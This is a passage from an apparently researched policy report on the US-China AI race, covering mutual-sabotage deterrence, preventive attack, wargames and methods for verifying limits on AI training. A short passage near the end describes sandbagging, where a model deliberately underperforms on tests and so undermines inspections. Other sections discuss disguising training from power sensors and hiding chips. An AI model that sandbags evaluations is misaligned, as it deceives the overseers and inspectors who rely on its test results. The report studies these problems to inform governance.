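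A few months' lead would be worth a large risk of disaster only if it brought a decisive advantage, and that assumption has the least support. Progress would have to keep accelerating, and the leader would have to stop its rivals from copying it, turn its lead into working weapons within months, and use them to defeat nuclear forces whose owners had been expecting such an attempt. If each step had an even chance and they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. They are probably not independent, because a system capable of one would be more likely to manage the others, so the real chance could be considerably higher. A government that cared only about the size of the prize might still race at those odds, but one that also counted the danger of losing control would have to ask whether racing raised that danger by more than it raised its own chance of dominance.

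## Whether rivals would attack to stop a leader

A government that thinks a rival is about to win the race to superintelligence might attack the rival's data centres, much as Admiral Fisher wanted to sink the German fleet in harbour. It might do so even without proof that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman treat this danger as a reason not to race. Some strategists instead want governments to rely on the threat of such attacks. They argue that if every power knows the others can wreck its AI projects, none will make a bid for dominance, and the powers will not need to trust each other.

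### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) named this position Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear stalemate between states that each have a secure second strike. Under MAIM, rivals sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

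Hendrycks and colleagues call this threat of attack the default, because it needs no treaty. AI projects are relatively easy to damage, and a state that feared for its survival would probably damage them. Its actions could escalate from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally missile strikes on data centres. They doubt that a state could shield a project against all of these, since a hardened site would take years to build and a rival could act before it was ready. They hope for a stalemate that delays superintelligence.

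The comparison with nuclear weapons is looser than the name implies. Under MAD, a state threatens to retaliate if its rival attacks. Under MAIM, it threatens to attack if its rival builds, which makes MAIM a standing threat of preventive attack. The threat can restrain a rival without starting a war only if four conditions hold:

1. Each power can see how far its rivals' projects have got.
2. All of them recognise the same red line, the point beyond which a project invites attack.
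3. Each can disrupt a project that crosses the line.
4. An attack on a project does not grow into a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose measures to make these conditions more likely. They want governments to explain the escalation ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited cyberattack for the start of a war. They also want data centres far from cities, better tools for sabotage, and controls that keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless regimes.

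### Seeing the project and the red line

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that reliable observation is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge. Satellite images can reveal a large data centre, but they don't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a system that will design its own successor. Inspections might show this, if governments allowed them.

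A state that knows little about what its rival is doing can miss a real bid for dominance. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, written by Oscar Delaney for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, considers the possibility that a sudden algorithmic breakthrough could catch China unawares. Delaney thinks this would be surprising, because progress has been fairly steady.

The state could also attack a harmless project. Suppose one suspicious project in twenty is a real bid for dominance, and an intelligence agency flags 90 percent of the real bids but also 10 percent of the harmless projects. Only about a third of the flagged projects would be real bids. A government that attacked every flagged project would mostly be attacking ordinary AI development, and its rival would have little reason to hold back, since doing so would not keep it safe.

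AI development has no event as easy to recognise as a missile launch. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about what they call intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2025 that MAIM needs red lines that come earlier and are easier to observe. The evidence from Anthropic supports him, since METR could estimate the company's speed-up only roughly, even with inside access. A foreign intelligence agency would know far less, and it would have to identify a threshold in a gradual process.

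Some vagueness can help deterrence, though. Karl Mueller points out in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that an explicit red line lets an opponent safely go right up to it, whereas a less precise threat might keep the opponent further away. That works when the opponent can tell which direction is dangerous, which may be hard in AI because the same training run may lead to both a better coding assistant and recursive self-improvement.

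### Disrupting the project

Sabotage has usually delayed weapons programmes rather than ended them. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, and Iran replaced them. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, after which Iraq put more people and money into a secret programme. An AI project may recover faster than these programmes did. A missile destroys chips and buildings, but copies of a trained model can survive on other machines, and researchers remember what they have learned. Delaney and Peter Wildeford, another analyst at IAPS, doubted in 2025 that mutual sabotage would work, partly for this reason.

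The United States would be an especially difficult target. Mueller thinks it would take more than "a few low-casualty pinpricks" to cripple the American AI industry, which has several leading companies and thousands of data centres. China could not count on a small, deniable operation to stop the industry, and a large attack would look like war.

Making projects harder to sabotage could be dangerous too. If they became very resistant to sabotage, including cyberattacks, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls a dangerously unstable situation. Security also helps prevent theft, which could put a model in the hands of terrorists or rival governments. But each improvement removes one of the milder options on the escalation ladder that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, leaving a frightened government to choose between doing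 nothing and doing something drastic.

Retaliation in kind does not solve the problem either. Mueller's later chapter cites *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary on MAIM, for the point that a state losing the race might happily give up its own project to eliminate its rival's more valuable one. If China disabled the leading American project and the United States disabled the leading Chinese one in return, China would have lost second place and the United States would have lost first. Deterrence under MAIM is therefore less mutual whenever one side is clearly ahead.

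### Whether an attack would stay limited

No nuclear power has launched a preventive war against another. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials discussed a strike on it in 1969, but both governments held back. States have been more willing to bomb countries that could not retaliate with nuclear weapons, as Israel did in Iraq and later in Syria. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND working paper by Burdette and Demelash, sets out the variables that shape the risk of preventive war and applies them to AGI. History is a good reason to expect nuclear powers to hold back again, but the paper identifies the circumstances in which they might not. The newsletter Import AI summarises the paper as finding that the race does make war more likely, "if people believe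 in powerful AI".

A simple calculation shows why belief matters so much. Let *p* be the chance, in a government's view, that its rival will win the race if left alone, *L* the loss it would then suffer, *q* the chance that an attack would prevent this, and *K* the expected cost of retaliation. Attacking is the better choice when *p* is above

*K* / (*q* × *L*)

The figures below are invented. *L* is first 100 and then 1,000, a value that might apply to leaders who expect defeat to end their state.

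| | Cost of retaliation (*K*) | Chance of success (*q*) | Attack if *p* is above (*L* = 100) | Attack if *p* is above (*L* = 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Missile strike** | 40 | 60% | 67% | 7% |
| **Covert sabotage** | 2 | 20% | 10% | 1% |

Covert sabotage looks attractive at low levels of alarm even though it usually fails. Mueller argues more generally that making an attack unlikely to succeed does little to deter it if the attacker loses almost nothing by trying. An open strike becomes attractive only at much higher levels of alarm, and if it carried a serious risk of nuclear war, *K* could be so large that no level of alarm would justify it. A government in the middle of the table has reason to begin with sabotage and hope that nothing worse follows.

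A rival that attacks may misjudge what follows, because the victim might not know who was responsible or might blame the wrong country. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* describes seven games, played between June 2025 and April 2026, in which China exploited American anger about AI and then physically attacked AI infrastructure. The players, who included former federal officials, struggled to distinguish protest from foreign influence, hacking and sabotage in time to respond. An attack that nobody can trace is hard to deter by threatening punishment, and if the investigation is slow during a crisis, angry leaders may guess who was responsible before it is finished.

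Replying to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage, so the impulse to sabotage will exist whether or not anyone writes a strategy about it. On their view, MAIM turns this impulse into deterrence, given the right stabilising measures.

The reply is a strong answer to the charge that MAIM invented the danger, but it is weaker on whether the conditions can be met, because an existing impulse to attack does not make red lines clearer or sabotage more effective. Root's game model for RAND also ends in mutual sabotage, but he treats that as the bad outcome both sides would like to escape. A government that publicly reserves the right to sabotage its rival, and builds better tools for doing so, also gives the rival more reason to hide its projects,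 which makes the first condition harder to meet.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, accepts that great powers facing subjugation have sometimes started preventive wars. He would have the United States and China rely on mutual restraint, assurances to each other, and resilience rather than threats of preventive war.

### What leaders believe about AGI

Even if Fearon is right that AGI could not overcome nuclear deterrence, a rival might attack because its leaders believe it could. Mueller argues in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that stability depends less on how close AGI is, or on what it would do, than on what decision-makers believe about both. He expects AGI no earlier than the 2030s, and expects economies and armed forces to take more than a few years after that to use it widely.

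False beliefs could also make nuclear weapons more dangerous. Rendall and colleagues warn that fear of a first strike, even if unjustified, might make states quick to launch in a crisis. A weaker state that was losing ground might automate part of the decision to launch so that it could retaliate even if an attack killed its leaders. The Soviet Union's partly automated "dead hand" system is a precedent.

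Mueller sorts the ways of averting an attack into three approaches:

- **Protect and preempt.** A state can defend its data centres, hide them, harden them or spread the work among many sites, including in allied countries. It pays most of the costs in advance, and an attacker can choose whichever weak point remains. This approach can also extend to striking the rival's means of attack first, which risks the war it is supposed to prevent.
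- **Threaten and respond.** A state can promise retaliation that would make an attack too costly. Nuclear weapons probably deter a large open strike on American or Chinese AI facilities, but a threat of nuclear war over a small act of sabotage is hard to believe.
- **Reassure and reward.** A state can make peace more attractive to its rival, for example through joint development, openness about its plans or continuing access to technology. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 because its leaders found the alternative intolerable, and Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AGI race feeling much the same.

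These approaches can interfere with one another. A state that leaves its data centres exposed to reassure a rival cannot also protect them fully. Sharing technology may ease a rival's suspicion but also make it better at attacking. Advice about where to build data centres conflicts too. Hendrycks and colleagues want them far from cities so that a strike would kill few people, whereas Mueller notes that placing them near civilians would help deter a strike by making escalation seem more likely.

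Mueller prefers measures that help one approach without harming the others, such as spare capacity and better ways of tracing covert attacks. He also advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential while its rival feels insecure. American AI companies have good reason to ignore this advice, because talk of a transformed world attracts investors. People who work on AI policy also face a dilemma, according to Import AI. They want leaders to understand how powerful the technology may become, but they know that this understanding could tempt leaders to attack. Mueller's advice is easier to follow if it means telling leaders about Fearon's doubts along with the forecasts, rather than withholding the forecasts.

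### Whether speed or delay is more dangerous

Two chapters in the same collection draw opposite lessons from the problem of belief. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, thinks the greatest danger is a long "pre-AGI zone", in which nobody knows how capable a rival is or what would provoke it. The early nuclear age, from 1945 to 1962, was a similar period, with crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that moving quickly could be safer than moving slowly, provided that governments and leading companies can follow one another's progress through published tests and the amount of computing power they use. AGI might then help by forecasting how a rival would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

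Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks speed is the danger. He points out that the leading companies' own safety policies allow them to relax safeguards if competitors do, and that outside testers now get days or weeks with a new model, whereas companies sometimes used to hold one back for months. Fast progress also leaves governments little time to think. The superpowers took years to work out the ideas and diplomacy that made the Cold War fairly stable, but AI could change the strategic situation in weeks. Brundage fears a "flash war", in which automated military systems respond to one another faster than people can intervene, as trading programs did in the stock market crash of May 2010. He also fears that a state which expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would feel it had to strike first.

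Much of this disagreement comes from their forecasts. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so a faster race might shorten the ambiguous period by a decade or more. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The progress of 2026 fits his timetable better than hers. If AGI is only a few years away, a faster race barely shortens the ambiguous period and leaves even less time to prepare.

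Kreps's history also gives her argument mixed support. The Cuban missile crisis came a year after satellites had ended most of the uncertainty about the missile gap, when Khrushchev could no longer hide how far behind he was. Better information can calm two states if each turns out to be less threatening than the other feared, but one of them can also learn from it that it is losing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result in a formal model. When neither side is close to AGI, reliable information about each other's progress removes the pressure to deploy unsafe systems. But a laggard that learns its rival is about to succeed may rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. The paper proposes combining verification with an agreement to share the prize, so that losing is no longer a disaster.

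Kreps does not recommend speed without openness, and she admits that openness is a prisoner's dilemma if one side shows its progress and the other hides it. Yet speed without openness is roughly what the world had by late 2026, when Anthropic was speeding up and largely keeping its reasons private. Her argument supports transparency more than it supports haste.

### Simulated crises and a plan to ride them out

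No state has yet attacked another to stop it from reaching AGI, so researchers have turned to games to study the possibility. RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game in which the United States or China might attack parts of the other's AI industry, either to secure a lead or to stop the other from reaching AGI first. The attacks can involve force, cyberattack or other means outside normal peacetime competition. RAND designed the game to explore when a competitor would attack, how beliefs about the speed of AI progress affect the risks that players accept, and what calms or destabilises the rivalry. RAND presents the results of the early plays as initial observations and hypotheses, so they are more useful as ideas to test than as estimates of how likely an attack is.

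Other games suggest that the danger is worth testing for. Academics have run one called Intelligence Rising since 2019, with players as government leaders and company executives. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments that saw themselves falling behind in the game sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its technology. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes an exercise in which the participants who thought AGI would bring a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive American response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. As Mueller's argument predicts, players in the same scenario recommended different policies depending on what they believed about the technology.

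Players in a game can start a war without anyone dying, so they may be more willing to use force than real leaders. The games are better evidence about which beliefs push people towards force than about how often leaders would use it.

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, April 2026) proposes a policy meant to weaken those beliefs. It borrows from the measures that stabilised the nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to survive attacks and develop ways to counter the new military capabilities that AI might give its adversaries. The strategy is meant to avoid a disaster whichever country reaches AGI first and to leave American leaders with as many options as possible afterwards, not to win the race or slow AI down.

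Rideout conflicts with MAIM. Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy requires AI projects to stay vulnerable, because rivals restrain each other by being able to disable them. Frelinger and Mueller want American projects to be hard to disable, and want the country to be able to cope with a rival's success. In terms of the calculation above, under MAIM the leader holds back because *q*, the laggard's chance of stopping it, is high. Rideout lowers *q* for anyone who attacks the United States. It also lowers *L*, the loss the United States would suffer if China won, so Washington has less reason to race or to strike.

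The strategy does not lower China's *L*. A Chinese government that feared an American victory would still fear it, and disabling American data centres would now take a much larger attack. Rideout would therefore be most stabilising if China adopted a similar strategy, just as the nuclear rivalry became safer once both superpowers had a secure second strike. The United States would itself benefit if China were confident that it could survive coming second. American companies would also have to pay for spare sites and stronger security that slow them down, and Mueller expects them to resist unless someone convinces them of the need. Resilience against a rival also does not protect anyone from an AI system that its makers cannot control.

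## Whether limits on AI could be verified

A limit on the most dangerous AI development would lower the risk of anyone building a system nobody can control, but each government would want to know that the other was keeping to it. In a stag hunt, where each side does best if both hold back, that knowledge can be enough to make restraint the better choice. The knowledge is hard to get, because inspectors who can tell whether a state is cheating may also learn how to defeat that state.

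### Seeing enough but not too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) examines why states so often refuse to let rivals check that they are keeping to arms limits. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and rivals that all cut back together could keep the same balance of power for less. The usual explanation for why they don't is that each fears the others will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman find this incomplete, because a state can prove that it is not cheating by allowing inspections.

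One argument is that verification involves a trade-off between transparency and security. Monitoring must be good enough to deter cheating, but it must not reveal so much about a state's forces that its rival would rather break the agreement and use what it has learned.

Inspections must be likely to catch cheating without revealing too many military secrets, and some invented numbers show how these requirements can conflict. Suppose a state would gain 4 by cheating undetected and lose 6 if inspectors caught it. It will keep the agreement if the chance of being caught is above 40 percent. Suppose also that each 10 percentage points of that chance require access that gives the inspecting side military knowledge worth 0.8, and that the inspecting side would lose 5 by breaking the agreement to use that knowledge. It will then keep the agreement as long as the chance stays below about 62 percent,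 so any level between 40 and 62 percent works for both sides. But if inspections revealed more secrets, so that each 10 points gave the inspecting side knowledge worth 1.5, the upper limit would drop to about 33 percent and no level would work.

In the model, an agreement needs no inspections if a state can see enough from outside, with satellites or spies. If inspections revealed only whether a state was cheating, an agreement would be possible however tempting it was to cheat, because the other side would spot the cheating at once and be no worse off than if it had never signed. That result depends on spotting cheating almost immediately, since a state that has paused its own AI programme needs time to restart it. In the model, a bigger prize only raises the standard that monitoring has to meet, whereas Aschenbrenner dismisses a safety treaty because the prize is so large.

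### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three periods. After the Gulf War of 1991, the United States wanted proof that Iraq had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes. Iraq had suspended them by 1996, though it hoped to resume them. Saddam Hussein still obstructed inspectors, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Coe and Vaynman think he obstructed them because he feared for his life. The United States was helping his opponents to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons also ran his security, so inspectors could not examine it without learning how to get at him. Senior American officials took his refusals as evidence of guilt. Other states might make the same mistake about a government that refused to open its data centres.

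Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could monitor compliance. Civilian aircraft factories could quickly switch to making bombers, and checking them would have required inspectors. France insisted on inspections because it feared Germany. Britain refused them, partly because it did not want France to see how low its own stocks of war material had run, which one minister called the "bareness of the cupboard".

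The superpowers limited long-range missiles in 1972, once satellites could count the silos. Limits on intermediate-range missiles were harder to verify, because satellites could miss their mobile launchers. American negotiators demanded inspections anywhere and at any time. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials then realised that they couldn't accept such inspections either, because Soviet spies could have used them to learn about American stealth and radar technology. The 1987 treaty allowed narrower access instead. At one missile factory, inspectors relied on a sensor that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted missiles. People who want to verify limits on AI are looking for a similar tool, one that would show whether a state was complying without exposing its secrets.

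These three cases are important because their arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. But Coe and Vaynman rely largely on what officials said to judge how severe the trade-off was, and officials who don't want inspections can cite security as an excuse. In their account of the 1987 treaty, for example, Soviet political leaders decided that their military's objections had more to do with bureaucratic excess and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power. AI companies and armed forces might also overstate what an inspector could learn.

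### The dead zone

Some technologies make this trade-off worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) sorts 24 weapons technologies by two variables. The first is distinguishability, or how easily military uses can be told apart from civilian ones, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. The second is integration, or how widely a technology is used across a country's armed forces and economy, which determines how much else inspectors would see.

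| | Narrow use | Wide use |
|---|---|---|
| **Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to an agreement. Example: long-range missiles since 1970. | Inspectors might see too much, but states can rely on spies or limited visits. Example: warships. |
| **Military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart** | Inspectors have to look closely, but states can tolerate it. Example: nuclear technology. | The "dead zone": inspectors have to look closely and would see too much. Examples: cyber weapons, drones, and satellites since 1970. |

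The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or a bomb, so only inspectors inside it can tell which it is doing. Countries let inspectors in because nuclear plants are isolated from most other things they want to hide. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from their nuclear industry, but did not mention any danger to their other military secrets.

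Satellites show how a technology can enter the dead zone. In the 1960s they did a few specialised jobs, and the superpowers agreed not to station nuclear weapons in orbit. By the late 1970s armed forces and businesses used satellites widely, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the Space Shuttle as an anti-satellite weapon, but the Americans refused. In 1984, the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a full ban and that inspections might expose too much. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

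Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to be in the dead zone too. A military system may differ from a civilian one only in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. Armed forces and companies are building AI into so many other things that this access could reveal a great deal. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states might do better to restrict what others do with AI than to limit who has it.

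This is a strong argument against limits on military AI but a weaker one against limits on training. A cap on the computing power used to train any model would apply equally to a bank and an air force, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could similarly have banned all mechanised vehicles, civilian as well as military. Such a ban would have been easier to verify but very expensive. A cap on training would cost less because people could keep using existing models, though companies whose value depends on the next model might disagree. Vaynman and Volpe's data set also leaves out components such as microprocessors, so AI's place in the dead zone is an extrapolation.

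Limits on a technology can also become easier to verify. Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the 1972 missile agreement, which followed the failure of a similar proposal in 1964. Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to a change in how the missiles were based. Both superpowers had moved them into underground silos, which made them easy to tell apart from civilian space rockets that still took off from open pads. If that is right, governments could make limits on AI easier to verify by changing how AI is set up. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report led by Oxford researchers, advises states to keep AI facilities away from sensitive military equipment so that later inspections would reveal less.

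### Counting compute

Algorithms and data are easy to copy and hide, but large-scale training needs thousands of specialised chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) argues that a registry could track each new chip from the factory to a data centre because so few companies can make them. The registry would need China's cooperation to cover chips made in Chinese factories.

Each chip can also do only so many operations per second, and compute accounting uses this limit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how it would work. A state would declare its large data centres and the work they had done. Inspectors would check that this work happened, followed the rules, and added up to roughly what the chips could have done. They would also look for undeclared data centres.

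The larger a data centre is, the more precisely inspectors have to account for its computation. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, does at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at a precision commonly used for training. If a training run achieves 40 percent of that, 10,000 such chips need about a month to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the House bill. Over 90 days they could do about 3 × 10²⁵. If inspectors can account for all but 5 percent of this, about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations could go undetected, too few to train a forbidden model. At a site with 100,000 chips, 5 percent over the same period would be about 1.6 × 10²⁵, which is enough.

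### Checking what the chips did

Counting chips does not show what they are computing, but their power draw gives a clue. Training regularly pauses to update the model, which leaves a recognisable pattern. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded a single Nvidia H200 chip for five seconds at a time while it trained models, ran finished ones or did work unrelated to AI. Their software classified 97 percent of the recordings correctly, including for models that were new to it. They then disguised training as ordinary use in four ways, and an improved detector still caught at least 99 percent of the training in three of them.

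These are good results for one chip in a laboratory. If the software had the same error rate across 100,000 chips, a single round of readings would misclassify about 3,000 of them, so inspectors would need repeated measurements. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) also shows that other work can look like training on a power meter. All five of its decoys, including a loop of calculations unrelated to AI, registered as training. This would not help a state hide a training run, but a state that was caught could claim it was running something harmless.

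Other researchers are working on similar methods. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) uses counters already built into the chips, so inspectors don't have to attach anything, but they do have to trust the chip's own readings. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) measures the current that feeds an H200 chip to check what its operator has declared. None of these methods would catch everything that matters. Automated researchers who are improving AI mostly run finished models, so in power measurements, part of an intelligence explosion could look the same as a customer-service workload.

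A fuller check would compare what a company says it computed with what it actually computed, without showing inspectors the model. The key is a hash, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file. Any change to the file produces a different hash, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash. Harack and colleagues combine hashes with a neutral data centre that both sides build and guard together. In outline, a check would work like this:

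1. A device on the data centre's network cables calculates hashes of the traffic and passes them to the inspectors.
2. The company keeps the data and declares what work it did.
3. The inspectors pick some of that work at random, and the company sends the data behind it to the neutral data centre in encrypted form.
4. Computers there confirm that the data match the earlier hashes, rerun the work and test whether it followed the rules.
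5. The inspectors learn only whether it passed.

Random checks can detect even rare false declarations. If 1 percent of a company's declarations are false and inspectors check 300 declarations at random, they have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false one. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) sets out requirements for a network device that would record all traffic entering or leaving a data centre as hashes. A separate site would rerun the work and judge whether it was legal.

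The chips themselves could also report what they are running. Some leading AI chips already offer confidential computing, which hides data from the machine's operator and lets the chip prove which code it is running. But China would have to trust a chip that an American company designed, and Harack and colleagues explain that nobody can check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, warns that the security of current AI chips would probably not withstand attacks by a determined state.

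Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs) are meant to solve this problem of trust. Each AI chip would share a sealed enclosure with a separate guarantee processor, which would record what the chip did, could block forbidden work, and would disable the device if anyone tampered with it. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that two rival blocs could each supply a guarantee processor for the same device, which would lock itself if the processors' outputs ever differed, so that neither bloc would have to trust the other's design.

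Inspectors would also take finished devices apart. If a factory slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production and inspectors examined one in every thousand devices produced, they would have a 63 percent chance of examining at least one compromised device. This is effective against large-scale cheating. But Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, and the same inspection would have a 0.1 percent chance of finding it.

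### How ready the methods are

| Method | What it could show | What it would miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Chip registry and satellite images** | Who owns most chips, and where the large sites are | What the chips compute, and small sites | Researchers already do a partial version from public sources |
| **Inspectors in data centres** | How many chips are there, and whether they are on | What the software does, unless inspectors see secrets | Available as soon as governments agree |
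| **Power sensors** | Whether activity looks like training | Which model the chips are training, if any | Laboratory tests in 2026 |
| **Network hashes and a neutral data centre** | Whether declared work is genuine and legal | Work on undeclared chips | Possibly months for the devices, a few years for the whole system |
| **Guarantee processors** | What each chip did | Chips made without them | Two to four years if integration is easy |
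| **Whistleblowers, interviews and spies** | Secret sites and false declarations | Secrets that insiders keep | Available now, but of uncertain effect |

The estimate for guarantee processors comes from *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which assumes a dedicated project. Owners would then need time to refit or replace their older chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that even a few prototypes could be useful, for example by letting rival governments test a model in a way both could trust.

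Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today but probably could after five years of serious effort. Their forecast uses pessimistic assumptions, including rapid progress in algorithms and training spread over many small sites. Baker and colleagues are also hopeful, but warn that cheats could probably get round the technical methods until researchers solve a long list of problems. The 2026 studies each deal with one part of a verification system, and nobody has yet shown that a complete system works between governments trying to deceive each other.

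If AGI is only a few years away, five years may be too long to wait. Scher and Thiergart (2024) offer a partial solution in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*: physical access can often substitute for technology that is not ready. In the bluntest version, which Koopmanschap and Barten include, inspectors confirm that chips stay switched off whenever they cannot verify what the chips are doing. Checking that a chip is idle reveals almost nothing about a company's models, so there is little trade-off between transparency and security. A complete halt would therefore be easier to verify than a rule that allowed some kinds of AI work and banned others, but governments would be much harder to persuade to accept it.

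### Hidden chips and cheaper training

All of these methods except spying and whistleblowing work best on data centres that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them and attributed about 1.1 million more to China. The remaining 3.4 million were spread among smaller companies and unknown owners. If one percent of those were held secretly and were as fast as an H100, they could perform 10²⁵ operations in about nine days.

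Satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Smaller ones look more like ordinary buildings. A hidden site with 2,000 chips would need about five months to reach 10²⁵ operations, and satellites might never notice it. Until a registry lets inspectors track all new chips, the number of hidden chips they would eventually have to find could grow each year.

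Better algorithms make this problem worse, because they reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. If that requirement halved every year, a model that now takes 10,000 chips for a month to train would need only about 300 chips for a month after five years. Governments would have to keep lowering the threshold, and inspectors would have to search for ever smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that enforcement would fail first at finding hidden chips.

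Governments could also restrict research on algorithms, but this is harder to check. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100 chips, or the equivalent, to develop about half of the algorithmic innovations behind the leading models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no reliable way to find every cluster this small. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, and testing them at that scale takes more chips.

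Scher lists 28 possible checks. Whistleblowers could receive large rewards, as they do from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Inspectors could work full-time inside AI companies, as they do at every American nuclear power plant. AI tools could read a company's code and report only whether it broke the rules. These measures are more practical while progress depends on a few thousand or tens of thousands of skilled people. Automated researchers would be much easier to copy and hide, though states might object less to intensive surveillance of software than of scientists. Scher's informal guess is that a ban would cut research on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, which would slow progress a great deal without stopping it.

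### Companies and their secrets

Private companies own most of the relevant data centres, which both helps and hinders verification. Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to be less risky at civilian sites in a country with a free press, because outsiders already know so much about them. By the same reasoning, China can learn more about American AI from newspapers, job advertisements and planning applications than the United States can about Chinese AI. During the Cold War, this kind of imbalance led the United States to favour inspections and the Soviet Union to resist them, and the United States and China might divide in the same way.

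Companies also have secrets to protect from each other. When states negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, the chemical industry pressed for limits on inspections to protect its trade secrets. AI companies have more reason to worry, because a few ideas may be worth billions. Anthropic kept evidence from being published even when its inspector was METR, which it had invited, rather than a foreign government. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that new tools could check compliance without exposing such secrets. If they work, companies would lose their best argument against inspection.

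### Abilities that nobody can measure well

An agreement might limit what models can do instead of how much computing power goes into them. This would address the danger more directly, but it depends on tests that even developers do not fully trust. METR reported in November 2026 that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure as they improved. Even with inside access, its estimate of Anthropic's speed-up ranged from 1.3 to 3 times. If a treaty had barred companies from more than doubling their old pace, that estimate could not have shown whether Anthropic had complied.

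A model might also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Harack and colleagues list this among the open problems of testing, along with the difficulty of judging systems made up of several models. If a model sandbagged unprompted, a government that wanted to cheat would not need to find its own way to fool inspectors.

These problems explain why most proposals rely on counting chips and operations. Counts are easier to check, but they are only a proxy for danger, and they become a less accurate one each year as algorithms improve. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that verifying compliance with a technical rule does not show that the rule keeps anyone safe. Negotiators would therefore have to revise the limits often, and each revision would reopen the argument about who gains from them.

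### The nuclear comparison and New START

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines how each of the verification methods that the International Atomic Energy Agency has developed over decades could apply to AI. Chips resemble enriched uranium in being physical, scarce and hard to make, but they emit no radiation that inspectors could detect, and owners can change how a chip is used in seconds by loading different software. Nuclear technology is also separate from the rest of the economy, while a single data centre may serve hospitals, banks and the armed forces at once.

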